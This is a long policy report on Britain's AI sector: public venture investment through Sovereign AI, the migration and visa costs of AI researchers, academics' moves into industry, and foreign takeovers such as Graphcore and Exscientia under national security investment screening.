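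A general shortage of money for AI is hard to see in 2026. British AI companies raised $15.4 billion in the first nine months of the year, according to Disrupts' *UK AI funding hits $15.4B in nine months*, although Nscale, which builds data centres, accounted for much of that. Ineffable and Fractile could choose among investors. The case for government support is stronger for early-stage companies whose technology takes specialist knowledge to assess, such as Callosum and Potential Sciences, and for things only a government can supply, such as a visa issued in a day.

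Some academic research supports public venture capital when it accompanies private money. James Brander, Qianqian Du and Thomas Hellmann compared companies across many countries in *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (2015). Companies with both public and private venture investors raised more than those with private investors alone, and much more than those with only public ones. They were also more likely to be sold or listed on a stock market, largely because they had raised more. Markets with more public venture money had more total venture money per company, which suggests that public funds mostly added to private investment instead of replacing it. But public funds may have picked companies that would have raised more anyway, and the data predate the present AI boom.

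The claim that public shares keep companies in Britain is weaker. A shareholder with 0.2% of a company can't stop it from moving its headquarters or being sold. The fund could make its support conditional on staying, but founders with other offers, who are the ones the government most wants, might then refuse it.

### The case against

Sovereign AI chooses companies itself, whereas the British Business Bank mostly invests through other funds. Travers Smith points out that this carries a different risk. Officials may favour companies that make good announcements or have well-connected founders. Sovereign AI has made nine investments in just over seven months, which suggests it is not the slow, bureaucratic fund some venture capitalists feared.

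Investing alongside private funds gives the government some protection against bad choices, as in Innovate UK's Growth Catalyst scheme, but it also makes it more likely that the company would have raised the money anyway. The safest companies to back are often the ones that need public money least, and the companies in the fund's largest rounds look like examples. The fund could reduce this problem by leading small early rounds and leaving rounds worth hundreds of millions to other investors. It would then lose money more often, and ministers would have to defend the losses.

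The government's roles also conflict. It owns shares in OLIX and Fractile and has £150 million to spend on novel chips. If it buys from either, it raises the value of its own shares, and a rival that loses the order may reasonably suspect favouritism. Doubleword's business is running open models, yet its contract includes helping the government compare them with closed models that run overseas. The Cabinet Office is responsible for both Sovereign AI and the AI Security Institute, so the same department promotes some AI companies and tests models for danger. None of this proves that anyone has made a biased decision, but the government should at least publish the size of each stake and keep the people who make its investments out of decisions about purchases and safety.

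### What would count as success

In *Venture capital support to small businesses* (2009), the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, criticised earlier government venture funds for lacking clear objectives and measures from the start. Sovereign AI's slogan, that founders should "start here, scale here, and win everywhere", also provides no measure of success.

The open competition for computing time offers the best test of whether this support helps companies. If the fund keeps its assessors' scores, researchers could compare companies that narrowly won time with those that narrowly missed it, as Howell did with American energy grants. If the support works, the winners should have raised more private money and employed more people in Britain after five years. Six winners are too few for a reliable result, so the fund would need to keep records over several rounds.

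The government's shareholdings need a different test, because the fund picks companies without a published ranking. Evaluators could compare those companies with other British AI companies that raised similar amounts in the same year, checking where their senior staff, research and headquarters are five years later. The investments as a whole should also recover their cost after inflation, since many will fail individually. A few famous successes wouldn't be enough to show that the fund had worked. Ineffable and Fractile, for example, were already worth billions when the government bought in, so their later success would be weak evidence that its money had made a difference.

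## Where AI researchers move: between countries, universities and companies

The ten free visas that come with a Sovereign AI investment are useful because British AI companies often recruit abroad. Gardiner & Theobald's *AI Labour Market Survey 2025*, a consultancy's study for the former science ministry, found that 38% of employers had hired someone from outside the UK. Companies also recruit from British universities, and some of the people Britain trains or attracts later leave. The figures on arrivals are imperfect, the best studies of moves from universities to companies are old, and hardly any figures exist on AI researchers who leave.

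### The foreign share of Britain's AI researchers

Non-UK nationals held 27% of the AI jobs at the surveyed employers in 2025, down from 32% in 2020. The share of employers with no foreign nationals in such jobs rose from 28% to 38%. Gardiner & Theobald suggest that visas, costs, Brexit and the pandemic may explain the change. But only 119 of the 3,940 organisations they approached replied, and 92 answered this question. A rise from 28% to 38% could be due to chance even in a random sample of that size, and this sample was self-selected.

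The foreign share of doctoral students is also uncertain. UKRI's 30% cap on international students doesn't apply to those who bring their own funding. HESA's statistics don't fully resolve the question because they classify students by where they lived before the course, as the Migration Observatory's *Student migration to the UK* (2026) explains. A French citizen living in Leeds before the course therefore counts as a UK student, and a British citizen living in Dubai as an overseas one. Universities UK's *Powering the engine* (2024) called for better data on what international research students contribute and criticised the lack of a stated government policy for making the most of them.

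The Royal Academy of Engineering found that 30.6% of the directors of spinouts founded since 2010, or 1,896 people, were foreign nationals. Americans were the largest group, with 537, followed by the Irish with 181 and Germans with 141. Only 70 directors were Chinese and 49 were Indian.

These figures are a poor measure of immigrant founders in AI. They cover spinouts in every field, and a director may be an investor's representative who lives abroad rather than a founder. American investors provide much of the later funding for British spinouts, which probably explains part of the large number of American directors. The figures may also miss some immigrant founders, because someone who came to Britain for a doctorate and later became a citizen may be counted as British.

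### Visas and what they cost

A student visa covers a doctorate. After that, a Skilled Worker visa ties its holder to a sponsoring employer. The Global Talent visa is for established or promising researchers and lets them change jobs or start a company. The Innovator Founder visa is for people coming to set up a business. The Migration Advisory Committee's *Talent routes review* (2026) examined the Global Talent and Innovator Founder routes for the government.

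The Royal Society's *UK immigration costs* (2025) compared the UK's upfront fees for applicants and employers with those in 17 other leading science countries.

| Visa | UK upfront cost, 2025 | Average elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Student | £2,852 | £240 |
| Global Talent, five years | £5,941 | £275 |
| Skilled Worker, five years, in a job that needs a PhD | £7,219 | £1,099 |

Most of the cost of a British visa is the Immigration Health Surcharge, a payment towards the National Health Service. Workers pay £1,035 for each year of their visa, all in advance. A researcher who brings a partner and two children on five-year Global Talent visas pays £21,174 in total, almost as much as UKRI's minimum annual stipend.

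The comparison makes Britain look somewhat worse than it is, because it leaves out later costs in other countries, such as compulsory health insurance, and British visas tend to last longer. A government spokesperson told Nation.Cymru, a Welsh news site, that private insurance abroad is often more expensive than the surcharge. That may be true over five years, when the Global Talent visa costs about £1,190 a year. But unless an employer pays, a researcher must pay the full amount before receiving a British salary. This is hardest for people in their early thirties with children and little saved, an age when many researchers choose a country to settle in.

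It is unclear how many AI researchers the fees put off. Of the 13 employers in the labour market survey who described difficulties hiring from abroad, six named visas and three named cost. Some also said work for defence and government customers requires security clearance, which recent arrivals often can't get because they haven't lived in Britain long enough.

The government has since made some routes easier. *More than 100 companies added to Global Talent visa host list* (Ingham, 2026) reports that companies including AstraZeneca and Jaguar Land Rover can now host researchers on that visa. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Budget unveils reforms to create Europe’s ‘most pro-business migration system’* reports that the October 2026 Budget changed the salary thresholds for Skilled Worker visas and expanded the routes for graduates of overseas universities. The Budget also extended the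 time skilled workers have before their visa is cut short after their job ends, to six months. That should help startups, because people are more willing to join a company that may fail if they will have time to find another job.

### Recruitment schemes since 2025

Shortly before it published its industrial strategy in June 2025, the government set up a Global Talent Taskforce to persuade researchers, entrepreneurs, investors and managers to move to Britain. The taskforce was to report directly to the prime minister and the chancellor, according to the government's *Leading lights of UK research spearhead search for world’s best talent*. The government's *UK Launches Global Talent Drive to Attract World-Leading Researchers and Innovators* also announced a £54 million Global Talent Fund, on top of £25 million already promised for AI specialists.

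UKRI runs the fund, which gives five-year grants to universities and research institutes that UKRI chose by formula. According to UKRO's *UK universities and research institutes delivering the Global Talent Fund announced*, the grants cover moving costs, research, and visas for researchers and their families, and the institutions don't have to add their own money. The fund is meant to attract up to 80 scientists, at about £675,000 each.

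All 12 institutions had recruited at least one researcher by mid-2026, according to the UK government's *More leading researchers brought to the UK*. One recruit, Bryony DuPont, is moving from Oregon State University to Strathclyde to use AI to make energy systems more resilient. Times Higher Education's *UK to reimburse visa fees for AI and quantum researchers* reported that two computer scientists are going to Cambridge. The fund is open to many sciences, so only some of the 80 will work on AI.

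The timing was good because uncertainty over research funding in the United States had made some scientists there willing to move. In Times Higher Education's *Talent race ‘wide open’, say US researchers heading to UK* (2025), two of the first recruits said that this uncertainty and a desire for home comforts had influenced them. An experienced researcher may also bring a team and supervise doctoral students for years, so the effect could extend beyond the 80 people recruited. It is hard to know how many of them would have come anyway.

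Paying visa costs for selected researchers is an odd way to deal with high fees, because the recruits universities compete for are the most likely to have an employer who would pay. A newly qualified machine-learning researcher who wants to join a five-person startup gets no such help unless Sovereign AI is a shareholder in the startup. Lowering fees for everyone on the Global Talent route would reach more of the people who might be put off, but would cost the Treasury more.

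### Pay, computing and joint appointments

Companies can offer AI researchers far more money than universities can. OpenAI paid Ilya Sutskever, a former student of the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, more than $1.9 million in 2016, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (Gofman and Jin, 2022), a study of North American professors who left for industry. Founding a company can pay even better. The professors' startups raised an average of $23 million in under two years, and a fifth of them were acquired.

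These rewards went to a few stars in the world's richest market, and they don't show what a typical British lecturer gives up by staying. The labour market survey has no figures for academic pay either, but it suggests that small companies have a similar problem to universities. A quarter of the employers who explained why they had struggled to fill AI vacancies said that candidates wanted too much money, and in interviews smaller firms described losing staff to employers who offered more.

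Researchers also leave universities for better access to computing power. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, needs large amounts of data and processing power, and companies have more of both. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) suggests that this draws deep-learning researchers in particular out of universities. Even with Isambard-AI, a researcher in Britain who wants to train the largest models still has to join a company.

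It is difficult to tell whether researchers move to companies for computing power or for pay. Companies often offer the most money to the people who most need computing, and Jurowetzki and colleagues had no data on salaries. The difference matters for policy because the government can give academics more time on public computers but can't match OpenAI's pay.

A joint appointment lets a researcher earn a company's salary and use its computers while keeping a university post. Of the 211 professors Gofman and Jin identified as fully or partly leaving their universities between 2004 and 2018, 70 kept a university affiliation. In Britain, David Silver and the three Oxford professors whom Google hired in 2014 also kept university posts. The university keeps an adviser for its students and a link to the company's work, but the professor has less time to teach, and the company may own the ideas that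 would once have led to a spinout.

### How many researchers move to companies

Jurowetzki and colleagues tracked AI researchers' moves between universities and companies worldwide, using the employers named on their papers. They collected 786,118 AI papers published between 2000 and 2020 and identified 60,701 researchers whose careers they could follow for at least five years. About 8% had moved from academia to industry, 89% had stayed in academia and 3% had been in industry throughout. Some researchers returned to universities, but more left for companies, and the net flow to companies grew over time.

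Companies tended to hire the most influential researchers. Researchers who moved to companies had about three times as many citations on average as those who stayed. At the five universities with the highest-rated research in the natural sciences, a quarter of all job moves by AI researchers were to companies.

The study also estimated that researchers who had worked on deep learning were about 76% more likely to leave in any given year than others of similar seniority in the same field. The gap fell to about 19% when the estimate also accounted for citations, output and co-authors. Much of the apparent demand for deep learning expertise may therefore be demand for successful scientists, many of whom worked on deep learning.

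Jurowetzki and colleagues matched each person who left with a similar one who stayed. Those who left rose about eight percentage points in the annual citation rankings relative to their matches, then lost 0.7 of a point a year. At that rate, the advantage would disappear in a little over ten years. Jurowetzki and colleagues see the decline as a sign that companies gradually absorb knowledge that would otherwise have been public. A simpler explanation may be that people who join companies spend more of their time on products as they become senior.

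The 8% figure leaves out a large part of the flow from universities to companies, because someone who publishes for the three or four years of a PhD, joins a company and never publishes again doesn't meet the five-year requirement. The study also handles joint appointments badly, because it assigned each researcher to whichever institution appeared on most of their papers that year.

No newer study appears to have repeated this work for Britain. The labour market survey is more recent, but it covers recruitment by employers and doesn't show how many lecturers university departments have lost. It found that 60% of employers had filled AI jobs with people starting their careers, up from 42% in 2020. The share recruiting through partnerships with universities fell from 22% to 5%, though the 2025 figure counts only each employer's main method, which may exaggerate the fall. Companies seem to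 be hiring more graduates while relying less on formal links with universities.

### Leaving Britain

People leave Britain for higher pay, a larger choice of employers or family reasons, or because their visa runs out. One large technology company told Gardiner & Theobald that the American AI market was "far more mature". Founders may also move because their company relocates.

Official figures are too broad to show how many AI researchers leave the UK. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) followed people who arrived on study-related visas in the year to June 2023. Two years later, 21% of those from outside Europe had left, as had 32% of those from the EU and a few neighbouring countries. These figures cover every subject and level of study. Two years is long enough for a master's student to finish and go home, but a doctoral student would still have been working on a thesis. Visa records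 also don't cover British citizens, so British machine-learning graduates who move abroad aren't counted.

The labour market survey can't fill the gap, because it went to employers in the UK and asked nothing about people who had emigrated.

Career records seem more promising, since researchers can use them to follow individuals from one employer to the next. Gofman and Jin used LinkedIn profiles, and the same method could trace British graduates. But people write their own profiles, some never update them, and others don't have one. Gofman and Jin checked four universities and found that their search had picked up 71% of the AI professors on average. If the professors they missed left at the same rate, the true number of departures was closer to 300 than to the 211 they counted.

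Papers and profiles can also give a misleading picture of movement between countries. A paper that lists an author's employer only as "Google" doesn't show whether the author works in London or California, so someone who moves from UCL to Google's London office could look like a loss to Britain. Nationality is usually missing too. A student who comes from China for a doctorate and then goes home looks the same as a British student who emigrates, although the first student went to school outside Britain and may have paid high fees for the doctorate.

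Nobody seems to have worked out how many AI researchers return after a period abroad. This matters because someone who spends five years at an American laboratory and then starts a company in London may be worth more to Britain than someone who never left. Tax records could be a better source than LinkedIn because they show when a person's British earnings stop and whether they start again. Researchers could link these records to lists of doctoral graduates without publishing anyone's name.

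### Whether departures cost universities future founders

The main worry about researchers moving to industry is that if the best professors leave, fewer students will learn the advanced skills they need to start AI companies. The counterargument is that former academics found companies, employ graduates, fund professorships and sometimes return to universities.

Gofman and Jin provide the best test of whether departures of AI professors affect how many graduates found AI companies, although their data cover only the United States and Canada and end in 2018. They studied 504 people who graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018 and then founded AI companies. For each university, they compared the number of these founders in each graduating year with the share of its AI professors who had left beforehand. They controlled for lasting differences between universities and for trends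 that affected all of them.

When departures of senior professors rose by one standard deviation, the number of students who founded AI companies later fell by nearly 5%. The companies that students started raised about 20% less early funding, or $1.66 million each. Both effects appeared only when the professors had left four to six years before the students graduated. The fall in founders was larger when the professors had left top ten computer science departments or specialised in deep learning, and among students with master's degrees or doctorates.

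The timing is the strongest evidence that lost teaching was the cause. Many of the affected students arrived after the professor had left. There was no significant effect on students the professor had already taught, who graduated within three years of the departure. That group should have been the most affected if the cause had been professors taking their best students with them into industry.

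Gofman and Jin also tested other explanations. Universities that lost professors continued to attract doctoral students with prestigious AI fellowships, so the best applicants don't seem to have gone elsewhere. Graduates of these universities also founded as many non-AI information technology companies as before, so the universities probably hadn't declined in general.

But the effect on the number of founders is small. The average university in the study produced two AI founders every three years, so a 5% fall means one fewer founder every 30 years. Even if all 84 universities had suffered such a rise in departures, the loss would have been about 25 founders over nine years. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarised an earlier version of the research, which had fewer founders in its sample and put the fall at 13% rather than 5%. Gofman and Jin published the final paper in the *Journal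 of Finance* in 2024.

Of the 211 professors who left, 62 did so to start AI companies. Those companies raised an average of $19.8 million at Series A, compared with $16.1 million for companies founded by people with doctorates. A country could therefore gain companies overall while its universities produced slightly fewer student founders. The study doesn't compare the gains from departures with the loss of student founders.

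British careers show how people and money can move between universities, large companies and start-ups. Jurowetzki and colleagues list Zoubin Ghahramani, the early investor in Wayve, among the leading academics who took jobs in industry, in his case at Uber. PolyAI's founders had also worked for large technology companies, and DeepMind has paid for professorships. But these are well-known successes, and nobody has counted the researchers who left for a large company and never went on to start a company, fund one or teach.

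The claim that departing researchers help the area around their old university has less support. In the North American study, 87% of the student founders set up their companies in a different city from where they had studied. If British founders behave similarly, a Sheffield graduate might start a company in London, which would help the country but do little for Sheffield. Half of the employers in the labour market survey were in London. A university outside the capital could lose its professors and have few of the resulting companies nearby.

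A British study could settle much of this by recording when AI academics left, whether they kept a part-time post, and how many companies their departments' graduates later started. It should also count companies started by the academics themselves and by people who had worked for them in industry. Gofman and Jin's main measure treats partial and complete departures alike, so it doesn't show whether joint appointments protect students. If part-time professors' students start as many companies as other students do, universities should agree readily to joint appointments. If they start fewer, a university would have good reason to ask the company to pay for another full-time lecturer.

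## Foreign ownership and the effect on national AI capability

Companies, like people, can leave Britain. Some move their headquarters, as PolyAI did when it went to New York. Others sell to a foreign buyer, and most of their staff keep working in the same place. How much the country loses depends on what the company supplied and whether anyone else could supply it.

### The parts of national AI capability

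A country's AI capability has six parts, five of which are fairly easy to check. The first three are laboratories that train leading models (those that compete with the best in the world), the design or manufacture of AI chips, and applied companies, which sell AI products to customers such as banks, hospitals and carmakers. The next two are the skilled people and computing power that all of these need. The sixth is control, the ability to decide whether to sell an asset, move it abroad, close it or refuse to supply it.

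| Part | Suppliers with roots in British universities | Who has control |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models | Google DeepMind; Ineffable Intelligence, which is still young | Google; Ineffable's founder and investors |
| Chips | Graphcore; Fractile | SoftBank; Fractile's founder and investors |
| Applied companies | PolyAI and Wayve; Exscientia | Their founders and investors; Recursion, an American company |
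| Skilled people | Doctoral graduates, and the staff these companies train | The people themselves |
| Computing | Few companies, but universities run the public supercomputers | The government, which depends on American chips |

Even British ownership of a chip company doesn't give Britain control over its chip supply, because Graphcore and its successors design processors but pay factories abroad to make them. The newest designers also have little to sell yet. Fractile plans to release its first commercial chips in 2027 (Harold, 2026, *Europe’s AI chip moment*). Tendrils, which is developing a highly parallel processor and a programming language for it, raised $30 million in November 2026 but has published no independently checked performance results.

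Computing has the same limitation. Cosine, one of the companies that received public computing time in April, is using Isambard-AI to train a model for sensitive industries (Covill, 2026, *AI firm uses Bristol supercomputer to train UK-controlled model for sensitive sectors*). A foreign supplier can't withdraw a model that Cosine holds on a computer in Bristol. But the computer's chips come from Nvidia, so Britain would still need an American company to replace or expand the machine.

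### Headquarters and owners

Spinouts founded since 2010 are worth £49 billion, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering, and £40 billion of that (about 80%) is in companies with headquarters in the UK. Those companies have also created 24,000 of the spinouts' 27,000 jobs. PsiQuantum accounts for £5.1 billion of the remaining value of about £9 billion.

PsiQuantum is a quantum computing company, so its departure is weak evidence about AI. Jeremy O'Brien, a Bristol professor, and three other physicists from British universities founded it in California in the mid-2010s, near the investors who later funded it. The company has since opened a laboratory at Daresbury in north-west England with £9 million from the British government, so some of its research jobs are in Britain, although its head office is not.

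The 80% figure is reassuring about where companies are run, but it doesn't measure who owns them. A company with its headquarters in Bristol can be wholly owned by one shareholder in Tokyo. Headquarters can also be hard to classify. The Academy's table of the largest funding rounds by British spinouts includes PolyAI's 2025 round, despite the company's move to New York. There appears to be no published figure for the share of AI spinouts' value that British investors own.

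The Academy's lists of leading investors show roughly when foreign money arrives. Only one of the twenty investors that have joined the most spinout funding rounds since 2020 is based abroad, the Dutch health investor NLC. Eight of the top twenty by total value of the rounds they joined are foreign, including Tencent of China, Temasek of Singapore and the American fund manager BlackRock. British investors dominate the many small early rounds, and foreign investors become much more important as companies need larger sums.

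### Why companies sell or move

The most common explanation for foreign ownership is a lack of money for later funding rounds. A company that needs £200 million to build a product has few British investors to ask, and foreign investors may prefer a company with managers and lawyers near them. A buyer can also solve the problem at once by funding the company itself.

Customers are another reason. Most of the world's largest buyers of AI chips are American cloud companies, and many of the largest drug companies and banks are also abroad. A British company that sells mainly to them needs senior staff near them, and its chief executive may eventually follow.

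Founders also compare stock markets. London's listing rules used to restrict the shares with extra votes that many technology founders want. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British markets, relaxed those rules in July 2024. Since November 2025, investors have also been exempt from the usual 0.5% tax when they buy a company's shares during its first three years on the London market. These changes remove two objections to listing in London, but they don't create the specialist analysts and investors that companies find in New York. Exscientia listed there in 2021 and the Cambridge chip designer Arm in 2023.

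A buyer may also offer computing power that a young company can't afford. This was part of why Google appealed to DeepMind. Recursion had its own supercomputer, with about 500 Nvidia GPUs, when it agreed to buy Exscientia. The government's offer of free computing weakens this reason for selling, except for companies that train the largest models.

Other European countries also lose companies to foreign buyers. The Academy lists six European spinouts sold for at least $1 billion each in 2025. American or Japanese buyers bought five, two from Oxford and three from Switzerland.

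### Graphcore

Nigel Toon and Simon Knowles founded Graphcore in Bristol in 2016. They developed the idea inside XMOS, an earlier chip company that came from the University of Bristol and that Toon was running. The Academy credits Graphcore to the university, though the link is indirect.

Graphcore designed a chip called the intelligence processing unit, or IPU, which has over a thousand small processors, each with its own memory. A GPU instead keeps most of its data in separate memory chips, and moving that data back and forth takes time and energy. A system with four of Graphcore's later chips could perform 1.4 quadrillion operations a second, according to SiliconANGLE (2024).

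Investors put about $700 million into the company, and in December 2020 they valued it at $2.8 billion. But in 2022 its sales were only $2.7 million, and it lost $205 million before tax.

Two difficulties probably explain much of this. Customers had written their software for Nvidia's chips and would have had to adapt it. Language models also became too large for the IPU's on-chip memory, which was less than a gigabyte, while a model with ten billion weights needs about 20 gigabytes at ordinary precision. Graphcore could divide a model among many chips or use slower external memory, but either option lost some of the design's advantage.

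Graphcore cut its staff by a fifth, to 494, and closed its operations in Norway, Japan and South Korea, according to a Reuters report quoted in insideHPC's *SoftBank Acquires AI Chip Company Graphcore* (2024). In October 2023 the company said it needed new capital within months. Data Center Dynamics reported that Graphcore began looking for a buyer in February 2024 and hoped to sell for more than £400 million.

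SoftBank, which already owned most of Arm, announced its purchase of Graphcore in July 2024. Neither side disclosed the price, but most reports put it at about $600 million (£470 million), although UKTN (2024) gave $500 million. Both figures are below what investors had put in. If investors have the usual right to recover their money first, a sale at that price can leave employees with nothing. UKTN reported that some Graphcore employees' shares had become worthless.

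Toon and Knowles both stayed, according to Sharecast's *SoftBank snaps up UK chipmaker Graphcore*. The company kept its name and its Bristol headquarters, with other offices in Cambridge, London, Poland and Taiwan, according to *UK AI Chip Designer Graphcore Acquired by SoftBank Group* (2024) by Orrick, its law firm. Sifted's *Graphcore acquired by SoftBank after months of speculation* (2024) reported that Toon promised to expand the British team "significantly".

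SoftBank has continued to invest in Graphcore. Harold reported in November 2026 that the company was receiving renewed investment and had again become a serious competitor for Britain's newer chip companies. Some of the growth is in India, however, where Graphcore announced in October 2025 that it planned to invest up to £1 billion over ten years and create 500 engineering jobs in Bengaluru. An independent Graphcore might also have hired in India, which has many chip engineers, but SoftBank now makes that decision.

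The sale of Graphcore probably preserved more of Britain's chip expertise than refusing it would have, because the company was running out of money and no British buyer had come forward publicly. However, Britain lost most of the possible profit from a recovery, along with any say in what the company does next.

### Exscientia

Andrew Hopkins, a professor at the University of Dundee, founded Exscientia in 2012 to design drugs with AI. Its software proposed molecules and predicted how well each would work and whether it might be toxic. Chemists made and tested the most promising ones, and the software used the results to choose the next set. The company aimed to find a good drug candidate after making hundreds of molecules instead of thousands.

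In January 2020 Exscientia and the Japanese company Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma announced a trial of a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder, which they described as the first drug designed with AI to enter human trials. The drug didn't progress beyond the first stage, but drug companies continued to sign large contracts with Exscientia, which by then had its headquarters in Oxford.

Exscientia listed on New York's Nasdaq exchange in October 2021, at a value of about £2.1 billion. SoftBank and the Gates Foundation bought $160 million of shares at the same time, and the German drug research company Evotec was already a large shareholder. Foreign investors therefore held a large part of Exscientia long before anyone bought the whole company, although its management and much of its research were British.

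Interest in biotechnology shares then collapsed, and in 2023 Exscientia stopped developing one of its main cancer drugs. The board dismissed Hopkins in February 2024. That August, Recursion, based in Salt Lake City, agreed to buy Exscientia for $688 million (about £540 million), roughly a quarter of its value at the 2021 listing.

Recursion and Exscientia had complementary skills. Recursion photographed cells after altering their genes or exposing them to chemicals, and trained AI to find patterns in the images that might suggest a treatment. Exscientia was better at designing drug molecules. Recursion paid for Exscientia entirely in its own shares, which gave Exscientia's shareholders about 26% of the merged company. They kept a stake in the company's future and took on the risk that Recursion's shares would fall.

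Recursion completed its purchase of Exscientia in November 2024. It kept its head office in Utah, an office in London and Exscientia's automated laboratory at Milton Park, near Oxford, where robots make and test molecules. When Recursion dropped several drugs in May 2025 to save money, it kept developing at least two cancer drugs that Exscientia had designed. A month later it announced that it would cut about a fifth of its staff across the company.

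Exscientia might have cut as many jobs if it had stayed independent, because it was short of successful drugs. The clearer loss to Britain is control over senior decisions, since managers in Utah now decide which drugs to continue and which laboratories to keep. Dundee had already lost most of its direct connection when the company moved its centre to Oxford, but the Academy still says Exscientia is a large part of why Dundee ranks sixth among British universities for the value of its spinouts.

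### Screening under the National Security and Investment Act

The government can stop some sales under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which came fully into force in January 2022. Anyone who wants to acquire more than 25% of a company in one of 17 sensitive sectors, including AI and computing hardware, must notify the government and wait for approval. They need approval again before raising their stake above 50%, or to 75% or more. A purchase completed without approval is legally void.

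The government normally has 30 working days to clear a notified deal or "call it in" for a detailed review. It can then approve the deal, attach conditions or block it. It can also call in deals outside the 17 sectors, including smaller stakes that give an investor material influence over a company. If nobody notified a deal, the government can usually call it in up to five years later.

SoftBank's purchase of Graphcore almost certainly fell under the compulsory rules because of Graphcore's chip designs. The Cabinet Office, which ran the system at the time, declined to discuss the case with UKTN. Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, welcomed the sale, and the government appears to have imposed no conditions.

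The Act also covers assets, which include land, equipment and "ideas, information or techniques" with economic value. Source code, algorithms and trade secrets can qualify. A buyer gains control of an asset by acquiring the right to use it or to direct how others use it, so a university licence can fall under the Act even if no company is sold. Universities don't have to notify the government of a licence, but they can, and they have good reason to if the technology has military uses.

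The first deal that the government blocked under the Act was the University of Manchester's plan to license its SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7 vision technology to Beijing Infinite Vision Technology. Each pixel in a SCAMP sensor has its own small processor, so the sensor can pick out edges or follow a moving object before it sends any data, whereas an ordinary camera sends whole images to a separate processor. This makes SCAMP fast and means it uses little power, which would suit a household robot or a military drone equally well.

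The licence would have let the Chinese company develop, make and sell products based on the technology. Kwasi Kwarteng, then the business secretary, prohibited it in July 2022 because the technology could help build defence capabilities that might threaten British security. The government can therefore block a university's licence to a foreign company even after both sides have agreed the price and the university's committee has approved it.

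The Act has large gaps as a way of keeping AI capability in Britain. It doesn't apply when a foreign company hires a researcher, and once a paper is public, there is no sale for the government to block. A British company can move its chief executive and main office to New York without being acquired. Many investors can each take a small stake without any of them gaining control.

### Recent decisions and the new definition of AI

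The government received 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026, 15.8% more than the year before, according to Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026). It issued nine final orders, down from 17. Eight attached conditions, and one blocked a joint venture that would have transferred assets from the graphene company Versarien to a Chinese partner.

The government called in 4.4% of the 1,220 notifications it reviewed. Goodwin's figure of 4.9% counts all 60 call-ins, but Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026) explains that six of those concerned deals that nobody had notified. According to the law firm Macfarlanes, the rate was 7.2% in 2022/23, fell the following year and has hardly changed since.

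The buyer's country makes a large difference to whether the government calls in a deal. Dechert reports that Chinese investors were involved in about 2% of notifications and 30% of call-ins, which implies about 24 notified deals and 18 call-ins. Even if all six deals called in without notification were Chinese, the government called in about half of the notified Chinese deals. American investors were involved in 28% of notifications and 23% of call-ins, which implies a call-in rate of about 4%. Purchases by American companies like Recursion are therefore unlikely to be called in, and the same is probably true of purchases by SoftBank.

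The government can allow a foreign takeover but set conditions to protect the supply of a technology. In 2025 it let an American company buy Oxford Nanoscience, which makes equipment for research at very low temperatures, but required it to keep manufacturing and supplying from the UK. *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a commentary from the defence think tank RUSI, gives this as an example of the government's concern about losing access to important technology. A similar condition would be harder to enforce on an AI company, because officials can check whether a factory is still open much more easily than whether a company's best researchers are still working on its most important model.

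The low number of orders may mean that few deals are dangerous. Goodwin also suggests that buyers may avoid risky deals. Four deals were withdrawn after a call-in during the year, and two of these involved academic research in higher education. The published figures don't show whether either was a licence or involved AI.

Delays can harm a company even when the government approves the deal. In 2025/26 the government took a median of 11 working days just to accept a compulsory notification, up from seven. The median times for the first decision and for a full review ending in an order add up to 137 working days, more than six months. A company in Graphcore's position, with only months of money left, might not survive that long without a loan from the buyer.

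The current AI definition dates from 2022 and covers companies that research or develop AI for identifying or tracking people, objects or events, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security. Designing drugs with AI doesn't by itself bring a company under this definition, although another sector's definition may apply. The AI definition also doesn't depend on how powerful the model is.

In March 2026 the government announced a new definition of the AI companies covered by the compulsory rules, in its consultation response *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026). The rules will focus on companies that create or modify AI systems and will no longer cover most companies that only use them. For example, the sale of a law firm will no longer need approval just because the firm licenses an AI assistant. Chip companies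 will come under a new semiconductor sector, which the government has deliberately kept broad.

The change should spare many ordinary businesses a pointless delay, but it helps university founders less because most of them create or modify AI systems. RUSI reported in late September 2026 that the changes still depended on new legislation, and the old rules remain in force until it takes effect. Since July, the unit that examines deals has belonged to BIST, which is also responsible for attracting investment. That may lead to better-informed decisions, but the department will have to manage a conflict between its two aims.

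### Whether foreign purchase helps or harms

Ministers argue that foreign ownership deprives Britain of the later rewards of its research. In the Cabinet Office's announcement of the Fractile investment, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, complained that "too much of the technology, industry and wealth" from British ideas ended up elsewhere. A buyer may keep the laboratory open but put the next factory, product team or stock market listing in its own country. It can also close the business when its plans change. The government has responded by buying shares in companies itself, but its stakes are too small to block a sale.

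Supporters say foreign takeovers bring money, jobs and experience. Oxford Ionics, a quantum computing spinout from Oxford, was sold to the American company IonQ for $1.1 billion in 2025, six years after its founding. IonQ has since advertised for experienced chip designers in Oxford. Large sales also encourage investors to back new companies, though Britain benefits less if most shareholders live abroad.

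Graphcore's history supports both sides. Before founding it, Knowles co-founded Icera, a Bristol company that made chips for mobile phones. Nvidia bought Icera in 2011 and began closing down its modem business four years later. Britain lost a chip company that had employed hundreds of people, but Knowles used his experience and his record with investors to start Graphcore. PolyAI was similarly founded after VocalIQ's sale to Apple. Fractile now plans to expand in Bristol, where earlier companies have trained many chip engineers.

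These people started again, but nobody has published a count of those who sold an AI company and then retired, emigrated or stayed with the buyer. The effect of a sale also depends on what the company supplied. If an American company buys a maker of customer-service software, a British bank can switch to another supplier. Replacing DeepMind, or a company with the only good design for a new type of chip, would be much harder.

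Research on British AI companies has not settled the argument over foreign ownership, because it has concentrated on where the companies are and how much they earn. *Code, Capital, and Clusters* (Ashraf, Coyle and Debnath, 2026) covers 4,392 AI companies and universities. At the end of 2024, 41.3% of those still active were in London, compared with 29.5% of those that had closed, based on where they were registered. London companies may therefore survive better, although they may also be younger on average.

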